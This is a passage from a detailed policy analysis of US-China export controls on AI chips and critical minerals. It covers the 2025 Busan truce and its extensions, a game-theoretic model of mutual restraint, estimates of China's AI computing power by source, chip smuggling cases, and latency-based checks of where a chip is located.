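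China prepared its own means of pressure after the ZTE case. A ministry newspaper published a series on 35 technologies that foreign suppliers could cut off from China, seven of them directly related to semiconductors. In April 2020 Xi told officials to increase other countries' dependence on Chinese production and so create "powerful countermeasures and deterrent capabilities", according to the CSIS study of China's strategy. The October 2022 rules came more than two years later, so they cannot have caused China's search for leverage, but they gave China reasons to use the leverage it found.

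Which country started the exchange depends on which measures count. China moved first if industrial subsidies are included, while the United States did if the starting point is controls on a major company's chip supply. The United States clearly moved first on country-wide controls on AI chips and their materials, in October 2022, though this does not settle whether the move was justified. In Axelrod's game both players know what a defection is, but here each government describes its own measures as security and the other's as aggression.

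### Interdependence as a weapon

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why such measures can be so powerful. Farrell and Newman observe that global business tends to become concentrated in a few hubs, because companies prefer the supplier or network that most others already use. Their custom makes it cheaper and better, which attracts more users. A government with legal power over such a hub can then use it against others. Economists and liberal political scientists had often expected trade to make countries more cautious, because they would depend on each other.

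A government can use a network hub against an adversary in two ways. It can deny the adversary access to the hub, which is called the "chokepoint effect". It can also collect information that passes through the hub, which is called the "panopticon effect" after a prison design in which a guard can watch every cell. The main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. By 2016 it carried 6.5 billion messages a year for about 11,000 institutions. The United States and its allies could use it to follow payments and to exclude a country's banks.

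Chip-making has similar hubs in ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, and the United States uses the direct product rule to extend its legal power over the foreign ones. China controls another hub, rare earth refining. Licences add something like the panopticon effect, because applicants have to name their final customers. A ministry that reads thousands of applications learns which foreign factories depend on which materials, and so where a refusal would hurt most.

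Farrell and Newman argue that a government needs both legal power over a hub and institutions able to use that power, such as the US Treasury office that enforces financial sanctions. China's history fits this argument well. China dominated rare earth refining long before it adopted an export control law in 2020 and detailed rules for dual-use goods in 2024. Its most ambitious controls came within a year of the 2024 rules.

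Farrell and Newman say oil is hard to use in this way because its supply is too diversified to have a single point of control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a related comparison with the 1973 oil embargo. Oil exporters could restrict supply, but China controls the processing of rare earths as well as much of their mining, so a buyer who finds ore elsewhere may still have nowhere to refine it.

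Gallium shows a limit to the theory, since China's ban on sales to the United States was not effective despite China's near-monopoly. For its controls to work, a country that dominates production must also be able to control resale, or restrict sales to everyone. China's rare earth licences of April 2025 restricted sales to everyone, which made them much more effective.

### Why China's replies became more costly

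China responded with a WTO complaint in 2022 and with controls that stopped car plants in 2025. The new laws help explain the change. So does the choice of materials, because magnets and coatings are harder to replace or reroute than a few tonnes of gallium. But China could have required rare earth licences before 2025, and it used rare earths against Japan in 2010 without any of the new laws, so its willingness to act must also be part of the explanation.

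In 2022 China still bought large amounts of American technology and sold a great deal to American consumers, and a harsh reply would have put both at risk. By mid-April 2025 Trump had raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, which would have ended much of this trade anyway. A government that is already losing its export market has less reason to fear retaliation. This would also explain why the most costly reply came in the tariff dispute, although China had been complaining about chip controls for much longer.

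China's success in restricting materials then encouraged it to impose more restrictions. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, a Bloomberg report, says that China's control of minerals helped to make Washington back down in 2025. The magnet shortage had brought American concessions in London, which gave China evidence that restricting materials could change US policy. It had no such evidence after the Micron decision or the gallium ban.

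Farrell and Newman had predicted that targeted countries would isolate themselves from a hub, build alternatives or exploit their adversaries' dependence on them, and China has tried all three. CSIS's study of China's strategy accepts that using a chokepoint encourages the target to escape it, but argues that the Biden administration lost little by acting because China was already pursuing self-sufficiency as hard as it could. The argument is persuasive about chips but incomplete about minerals. China was already building leverage over its mineral customers, but it still had to decide when to use it, and each American measure made using it easier to justify at home.

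Axelrod's results suggest another drawback of China's early restraint. His tournaments persuaded him that a player should respond to a provocation quickly and moderately. A slow response lets the other player conclude that defection works, and a delayed response may be so large that it causes more trouble. China took seven months to answer the October 2022 rules with anything that affected an American company, and Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Washington might have done so anyway, since BIS was closing gaps that Nvidia had found. China's October 2025 rules came quickly but were not moderate. Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November and new controls on critical software, and the two leaders met in Busan two days before the deadline.

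## The truce of October 2025 and its test

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025 and agreed to pause their most recent measures for about a year. Both sides also eased tariffs. The main controls on AI computing stayed in place, including most of China's licensing and the US limits on AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chip-making machines.

### What each side agreed to

MOFCOM published its version of the deal in a statement on 31 October. The White House published a longer version a day later, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The table combines these with the notices that put the suspensions into force.

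| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026 | Suspended the six notices of October 2025 until 10 November 2026, and the ban on mineral sales to American buyers until 27 November 2026 |
| Tariffs | Cut the fentanyl tariff by 10 percentage points and kept the higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026, with 10 percent in force | Suspended the retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 |
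| Shipping | Suspended its measures against Chinese shipping for a year | Agreed to remove its own countermeasures and sanctions on shipping companies |
| Companies | No commitment | Agreed to end investigations of American chip companies, suspend or remove the blacklisting of some American firms, and let the chipmaker Nexperia resume exports from its Chinese factories |
| Purchases and drugs | No commitment | Agreed to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028, and to restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl |

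The Affiliates Rule was the only American export control suspended under the truce, and it had been in force for about six weeks. Most of the controls China suspended were equally new, except the December 2024 mineral ban, which American buyers had largely avoided by buying through third countries.

Both governments paused some controls but kept older ones in force. GvW's *China Export Control Update* (2025), a law firm's briefing, illustrates the Chinese controls with a German exporter. The company could again send Chinese gallium wafers to a civilian chipmaker in the United States, subject to ordinary licensing, but it still could not send magnets containing Chinese terbium to an American defence contractor.

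The two accounts differ on general licences, and the difference later caused trouble. The White House wrote that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers around the world, and called this the "de facto removal" of every such control since 2023. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2025), the notices MOFCOM issued after the summit did not mention general licences, and the ministry announced no change to the rare earth licensing of April 2025. The United States therefore expected minerals to flow freely, although China's own legal texts committed it only to pausing certain measures.

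Either side can reverse its part quickly. BIS can bring back the Affiliates Rule without further notice, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) points out. MOFCOM can restore the mineral ban by letting its suspension expire.

### The unwritten bargain

Neither government listed a promise by Washington to stop adding technology controls. But Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the truce rested partly on a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and critical minerals would flow from China to the United States (The Business Times, *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*, 2026).

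Chinese officials have spoken as though such an understanding existed, saying that the American rule on rented computing, issued on 16 November 2026, ran counter to the consensus between the two sides. The rule did not bring back the Affiliates Rule or break any other term on the published lists, so their complaint makes sense only if they thought Washington had promised more. American behaviour before November also fits the account, since the main change to the chip controls after Busan was an easier review of H200 sales. But a tacit promise has no agreed wording. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics noted that Washington presented the rule as closing loopholes, which the understanding might allow, while Beijing could treat it as a new restriction.

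The American complaint about minerals has the same weakness. US officials have repeatedly said that rare earth magnets are not arriving in the volume or at the pace they expected. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, cites an unnamed think tank's finding that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States fell 75 percent in the year after Busan. The figure is weak evidence without a named source, though it is close to the fall in yttrium oxide shipments. Even if shipments fell that far, China could say that it was applying the April 2025 licensing rules, which it never agreed to suspend.

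### Three summits and a shorter truce

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and China pledged to buy Boeing aircraft. Xi visited Washington in September. On 23 September, before the leaders' talks, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the truce would be extended from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. He told Fox News that he had just met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, to see whether they "could do a bigger deal", according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent also said that China was keeping its soybean promise but falling short on other farm goods.

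The summit made no progress on rare earths or chip controls, according to MercoPress' *Trump and Xi end the state visit with the trade truce extended* (2026). The two governments agreed in September on a reciprocal tariff reduction worth $30 billion. The reduction had not taken effect in late November, when MOFCOM urged Washington to speed up its internal procedures.

In early November both governments put the extension into law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and MOFCOM extended the suspension of its October 2025 notices. The pause in the mineral ban was due to end on 27 November, and MOFCOM did not yet extend it. In a video call on 6 November, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, complained to He Lifeng about magnets, and Bessent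 demanded that China immediately do everything it had promised in Busan.

### November 2026

The rule on rented computing came ten days after that call and a few days before Trump and Xi were to meet again, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The scandal around Jensen Huang and a Chinese-linked customer of Nvidia explains the timing better than the American complaint about magnets does, though the complaint may have made officials more willing to issue the rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to that scandal.

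China's foreign ministry described the rule as "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM was more specific, promising countermeasures if the United States "persists" and asking for consultation in the same statement, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The condition was convenient for Beijing because Washington could meet it by enforcing the rule loosely, without withdrawing anything.

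The ministry extended the suspension of China's ban on mineral sales by two months, in a one-sentence notice dated 23 November and published the next day. China could easily have retaliated by letting the ban return on 28 November. Around the same time, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets, which helped to meet the pledge made in May.

Nvidia had reinstated Huang the day before the notice appeared, and some observers connected the two events. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official for East Asia, told Bloomberg that China had probably already planned the extension but may have announced it several days early as a message to Trump. In the same report, carried by Hindustan Times, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that Beijing recognised the "different practices" of American agencies and was showing patience while Washington decided what it wanted.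 Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, also in the report, said that China was keeping the AI dispute apart from the truce but "retains a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further".

That switch consists largely of the suspended measures, which China can threaten to use without writing anything new. China also gave up little by extending the suspension in November, because restoring a ban that American buyers could avoid would have angered Trump without hurting their companies much. The extension is therefore only modest evidence of Chinese restraint. The rare earth notices of October 2025, whose suspension ends on 10 January, are much more powerful, so a decision to leave them unused would be stronger evidence.

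Xi also has reasons at home to avoid a confrontation. The Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027, at which most observers expect him to win a fourth term, and an anti-corruption purge has already reached four Politburo members in this cycle. The rule may also have helped Chinese chipmakers. Shares in the AI developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell by more than 6 percent on 17 November, but shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 percent because investors expected more demand for domestic chips.

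### The tariff of 20 or 40 percent

On 25 November, a day after China's extension, the United States proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The proposal followed an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The US Supreme Court had struck down earlier tariffs on Chinese goods, which weakened the American side of the Busan exchange because Washington could no longer offer to keep them suspended. Section 301 gave it a legal basis for new tariffs that it could offer to suspend.

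The proposal is less hostile than it may appear. The rate is within the bounds of the truce, and China has previously indicated it would accept about this level, according to Business Standard's *Trump seeks to keep leverage over Xi with 40% China tariff threat*. Deborah Elms of the Hinrich Foundation, which studies trade, reads 20 percent as a combined cap on the duties from two investigations, one of which, on forced labour, had led to a 12.5 percent duty in July. Washington also exempted the goods covered by the $30 billion arrangement, as MOFCOM acknowledged, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026).

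The rate would double to 40 percent if trade talks collapsed or, according to one American official, if Beijing did not comply with the 2025 deal. Washington has not explained exactly what would trigger the increase. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thinks the threat is meant to secure mineral shipments and farm purchases. MOFCOM said on 26 November that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures".

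China's next control came on 30 November, when MOFCOM announced that exporters would need licences from 29 December for certain legged robots, their joints and related software. The limits cover machines that can, for example, move at 20 kilometres an hour and work above 55°C. Bloomberg called this a tit-for-tat move, because Washington had restricted some foreign-made robots in July, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). The four-month gap and the choice of goods make it unlikely to be a response to the chip rule. The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) quotes Citi analysts who saw no immediate effect on the supply chain. Further controls on some AI and biotechnology products are reportedly planned, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German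 investors' website that relays Reuters.

The reported bargain would restrain American technology controls in general, but on the Chinese side it covers only minerals. China could therefore add controls on robots without breaking it, although an American official might reasonably ask why only the United States had to stop adding controls.

### When mutual restraint pays

A simple repeated game shows what sustains such a truce. In each round, each government either holds back or imposes a new control. Suppose a government that imposes a control gains 4 points, because the control slows its rival, and the rival loses 10. Each government then scores 0 if both hold back and 4 − 10 = −6 if both impose controls. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the prospect of later rounds can make restraint worthwhile.

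Call the chance of another round *w*. A government that breaks the truce gains 4 now. If the other side answers in the next round, the first government loses 10, but only if there is a next round, so its expected loss is 10*w*. Restraint pays if 10*w* is more than 4, which means that *w* must be above 40 percent. In general:

*w* > gain from one's own control ÷ loss from the other side's control

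The threshold is still 40 percent if the breach ends the truce for good. The government then scores −6 in every later round, for an expected total of −6*w* ÷ (1 − *w*). When *w* is 40 percent, this total is −4, which cancels the first gain.

| Situation of the government deciding | Gain | Loss | Restraint pays if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| It halves its own dependence on the rival | 4 | 5 | 80% |
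| It cuts its dependence further | 4 | 3 | Never |
| The rival halves its dependence | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| The rival answers one round late | 4 | 10 | 63% |

A government has less reason for restraint when it depends less on the other side's exports. If the United States found other sources of yttrium and magnets, it could impose new chip controls with less fear of retaliation. Trump promoted deals to secure such sources on 17 November, at a meeting with the leaders of India, Australia and Japan. Similarly, China could restrict mineral exports at less risk if it had enough chips of its own.

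Chinese self-sufficiency has the opposite effect on the United States. If Chinese companies need fewer American chips, an American control achieves less, so Washington has less reason to impose one. But a truce requires both governments to hold back. Suppose China halves its dependence, the threshold is 20 percent for the United States and 80 percent for China, and both governments put the chance of another round at 60 percent. The United States would still hold back, but China would not.

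The last row is relevant to China's patience in November. If the reply to a breach comes a round late, the government that broke the truce gains its 4 points twice before it loses anything, and the condition becomes *w* × *w* > 0.4. A slow reply therefore makes a breach more attractive, unless the side considering one expects a larger reply. The threat of a 40 percent tariff makes a breach less attractive by adding to what China would lose. If the total loss rose from 10 to 16, the threshold would fall from 40 to 25 percent.

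A short horizon lowers *w* itself. The September extension cut the period of the truce from a year to two months. A shorter period need not be harmful, because the two governments can renew the truce many times and respond to each other quickly. But if officials begin to doubt the next renewal, they have less to lose by acting first. A similar problem arises if one side expects its leverage to run out. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said that China's priority was to wean itself off the United States "within the next two to three years". New rare earth plants outside China may start operating over a similar period. Each government can therefore expect its threats to lose force, which makes it more tempting to carry them out while they still work.

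### What the game leaves out

The game's numbers are invented, and even the governments don't know the real ones, which depend on factors such as how long yttrium stocks would last. The game also assumes that each side can see what the other has done. But China can slow magnet shipments by leaving licence applications unanswered, which American officials cannot easily tell from ordinary bureaucratic delay, and the United States can issue a strict rule and then approve most applications. Each government may therefore overlook a real breach or punish the other for one it only imagined.

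The game treats each government as a single player, but several agencies make American policy. Zhou Mi's explanation that these agencies have different practices lets Beijing regard the November rule as something less than a decision by Trump. The details do not quite support this reading, because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent negotiates the truce. The people who wrote the rule presumably knew how it might affect the talks. Still, Trump's support for Huang a week later gave Beijing grounds to think that Trump himself preferred to sell chips.

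Domestic politics can also make a measure attractive. The rule appeared soon after the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and during the Nvidia scandal, when the administration had reason to look tough on China. In the model, a government restricts its rival to slow it down, but an American official may also do so to answer critics in Congress. A Chinese threat of retaliation has less effect on that motive.

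### Three bills that the truce does not bind

Congress took no part in the Busan deal, and in early December 2026 it was close to passing three bills that would tighten the controls. The AI Overwatch Act covers sales of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act covers tracking them, and the MATCH Act covers chip-making machines. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, and Eastland reported that they expected to release the final text within days.

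A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, got a related bill removed from the defence package. That bill would have let American companies buy AI chips before exporters could send them to China. This time the measures survived the stage at which the administration usually asks for final changes, and they have strong supporters in both parties. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the chip companies cannot count on a friendlier Congress if they delay the bills.

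The defence bill also faces opposition. Twelve senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. One of them is Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three chip bills. Congress also has to settle government funding by 11 December. These disputes have little to do with chips, but they could delay or stop the chip measures.

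If the bills pass, Beijing will have to decide whether they count as the further chip move that Zhao had in mind. They would also give China less to gain from cooperating. Trump can suspend the Affiliates Rule as part of a deal because BIS wrote it under powers he directs, but he could not simply suspend a control that Congress had made compulsory. Chinese officials might still find a fixed law easier to accept than rules that change with each scandal in Washington.

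### Miami and the dates after it

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The United States had cut back the summit's agenda by July, leaving it largely a setting for this meeting, according to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*. The two governments are negotiating a further extension of the truce, and the $30 billion tariff arrangement is the most obvious thing to complete. A wider settlement of rare earths and chip controls seems unlikely, because neither the Washington nor the Shenzhen summit produced one and the disagreements have since grown.

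| Date | What happens unless someone acts |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2026 | China's robot controls begin |
| 1 January 2027 | The Pentagon can no longer buy magnets containing Chinese material |
| 10 January 2027 | The tariff truce ends, and the Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 notices return |
| 27 January 2027 | China's suspension of its ban on mineral sales to the United States ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centres need an American licence to keep serving large Chinese customers |

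MOFCOM's two expiry dates are 17 days apart, as they were in November 2026. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told VOA that the mineral suspension "approximately aligns" with the tariff deal. The gap is useful to Beijing because, if the rest of the truce lapses on 10 January, China can watch what Washington does for two and a half weeks before the Chinese ban on mineral sales returns.

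## China's computing power by source

The truce left the main American chip controls in force, and their effect depends on how much computing power Chinese companies have and where it comes from. China's industry ministry publishes a national total, but it is of little use to outsiders. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that in April 2026 this total was more than 6,000 times the figure for China in the Top500 list of supercomputers. Owners submit machines to that list voluntarily, and it ranks them by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses. Researchers therefore try to make their own count of the chips.

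### A count of 2.8 million

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
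| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal imports and Chinese chips are based on sellers' accounts and company reports. For smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time picking a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, and took the middle result. That result is only as good as the ranges chosen. News of one large smuggling case raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

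A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much computing Chinese AI companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk admits that this involved more guesswork, so the match supports the order of magnitude rather than the exact number. In a speech that a reader cited under the first article, the Chinese government put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. If officials counted 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million inside China.

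The Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. Growth during the year can explain most of the difference from ChinaTalk's April figure of 2.8 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to add 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and overseas data centres with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 between January and October. Together these additions would raise ChinaTalk's figure to almost 4.4 million.

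### Chips made by Chinese companies

Huawei designed about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents in the domestic count. Alibaba came next with about 70,000, followed by Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu and several smaller firms. These chips are only loosely "made in China." According to Epoch AI, an Ascend 910C that was taken apart contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. The 910C was Huawei's best AI chip of 2025.

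Foreign parts still matter in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, up from 800,000 in 2025, and reached this number by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
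| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only about one chip in six has Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only just begun to produce it in volume. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the American controls of December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage, using slower memory in the 950PR, which processes users' questions, and saving HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers.

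Older lithography machines also limit SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's processors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and its next process will fit only about 20 percent more. A designer can compensate with a larger die, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random, the share of working dies falls exponentially with area. Huawei used two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C and two of about 400 in the 950. If 40 percent of the smaller dies work, which is the yield industry insiders report for advanced Chinese chips, only about 22 percent of the larger ones would (0.4 raised to the power 665/400). Huawei probably chose smaller dies to improve its yield. The Ascend 950 has about half the H100's processing power.

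Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, roughly four times as many as Huawei, and on paper its B300 is about seven times as powerful as Huawei's Ascend 950. Nvidia's chips total 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's 880,000, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total. At the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei reaches only 6 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations also puts the figure at 4 percent in 2026, falling to 2 percent in 2027, on assumptions about Huawei's production that it calls very aggressive. The Institute for Progress expects considerably less from Huawei than Epoch AI does. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites its estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s this year, or at most about 565,000 H100-equivalents.

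H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, where Huawei's chips are weakest, so they can understate how useful those chips are. At an assumed price of $20,000, a 950DT provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300 at $40,000. But H100-equivalents can also overstate the chips' usefulness, because Huawei's immature software leaves more of each chip idle. Sales figures confirm the growth. Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), and Chinese factories can barely keep up with the orders.

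Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia can therefore produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei can with Chinese HBM. By 2028 Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 to 1 as CXMT expands, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to widen to 9 to 1, so Nvidia would still be about 100 times ahead. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers gave it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

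These forecasts depend on CXMT's plans and on yields that nobody outside the company knows. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be a huge increase, but at most 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Legal imports

Chinese companies legally imported 460,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, almost all of which needed no American licence. They bought A100s first, then the A800s, H800s and H20s that Nvidia made for them. Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide without reporting how many went to China.

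H20s make up nearly half of this total. ChinaTalk counts 1.5 million of them as 224,000 H100-equivalents. This understates how many users they can serve, because the H20's strength is its memory.

Licensed sales have added little to China's computing power so far. If all of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from them in its latest quarter came from H200s at $25,000 each, those chips would increase the legal stock by about a fifth. The nearly 880,000 chips that BIS approved would have almost tripled it.

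### Rented chips

Nobody has a good count of the chips Chinese companies rent, because cloud companies do not disclose which customers use them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) sets an upper limit of about 9 million H100-equivalents by subtracting the chips American laboratories rent from the world's AI chips and estimating how much of the rest Chinese companies could use. Adding up the deals reported in the press gives about 670,000, which is much closer to the truth according to the post.

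In November 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It described this as a fifth of all their compute, which implies a total of about 6 million, and a third of the compute they could use to train the most advanced models, which implies about 3.6 million. The second share counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which include most rented chips, whereas many of the chips in China are in smaller clusters.

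The Institute for Progress's figures fit this fairly well. The institute puts rentals at 1 million out of 4.6 million this year, or 22 percent, and expected 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027, or 32 percent. Its figure of near a third is therefore a forecast, while the other is a share of large clusters. The institute made its forecast before BIS issued its November rule on rented computing, so the forecast is now an estimate of what might have happened without the rule.

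ChinaTalk had put the rented share above a third in April. The share fell mainly because the estimated total grew while the estimate for rentals barely changed. The nearly unchanged rental estimate is a little doubtful, since Epoch AI's data show about 700,000 H100-equivalents coming into use in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam from January to October. Either the April estimate was too high or it included data centres that were not yet running. Three sites in Johor account for 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, so officials could enforce much of the rule by watching only a few buildings. ChinaTalk calculates that each tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's large clusters by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

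### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The first of its two methods starts with the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted from legitimate supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected cases, assuming that investigators had found between 10 and 80 percent of the trade, with 25 percent as the middle value, and got about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, and gives about 700,000.

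The two methods share some evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they were independent. The assumed detection rate matters most, and Epoch AI took it partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud because it had no closer data.

Epoch AI estimates almost 50 percent more smuggled compute than ChinaTalk does, mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were powerful Blackwell chips. It also puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's compute, compared with about a sixth in ChinaTalk's table. Most of this difference arises because Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of China's total. Replacing the 452,000 in ChinaTalk's table with Epoch AI's 660,000 and removing the rented chips gives 33 percent.

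In the largest single case, American prosecutors indicted Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others on charges of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Officers arrested Liaw on 19 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). The prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion went to a company in South-East Asia that passed most of them on, and specifically that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents, half the total for its list of cases. The charges are unproven, and prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself.

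Trade statistics suggest smuggling on a similar scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because the sender has to hide the shipment from Malaysian and American officials, while selling the chips in China is legal. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. However, customs statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone without being counted as exports, and some of the servers may be the ones in the indictment.

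Documents that name individual chips account for far smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS considers these totals almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the records mention by name. The same study covers Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware into South-East Asia from 2022 to 2025, but these imports are not proof of smuggling.

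The Information alleges that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the allegation, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. If the allegation is true, Epoch AI's middle estimate is probably too low, because its list attributes only about 50,000 missing chips to Megaspeed.

Customs seizures are tiny by comparison. Malaysian officers seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million at Kuala Lumpur airport on 15 October 2026 and another 72 servers in June, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). At eight chips per server, the two seizures would total about 800 chips.

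Nvidia argues that smuggled servers do not last long because it does not provide support or software updates for them. Chinese companies have still used smuggled chips, including Blackwells, to build several large clusters in China, although industry insiders say these clusters are far from enough for training, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

### Checking where a chip is

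The Chip Security Act is a bill in Congress meant to detect smuggling after chips leave the United States. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had diverted the chip. The department could choose software, hardware or physical measures, such as location checks or on-site audits.

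A location check can rely on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance in km = 200 × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away, consistent with being in Johor. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its response, but cannot make it look nearer. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's key and keeps it on another machine in Malaysia. Because a slow network can also make an honest customer look suspicious, the method needs trusted servers near where customers keep their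 chips.

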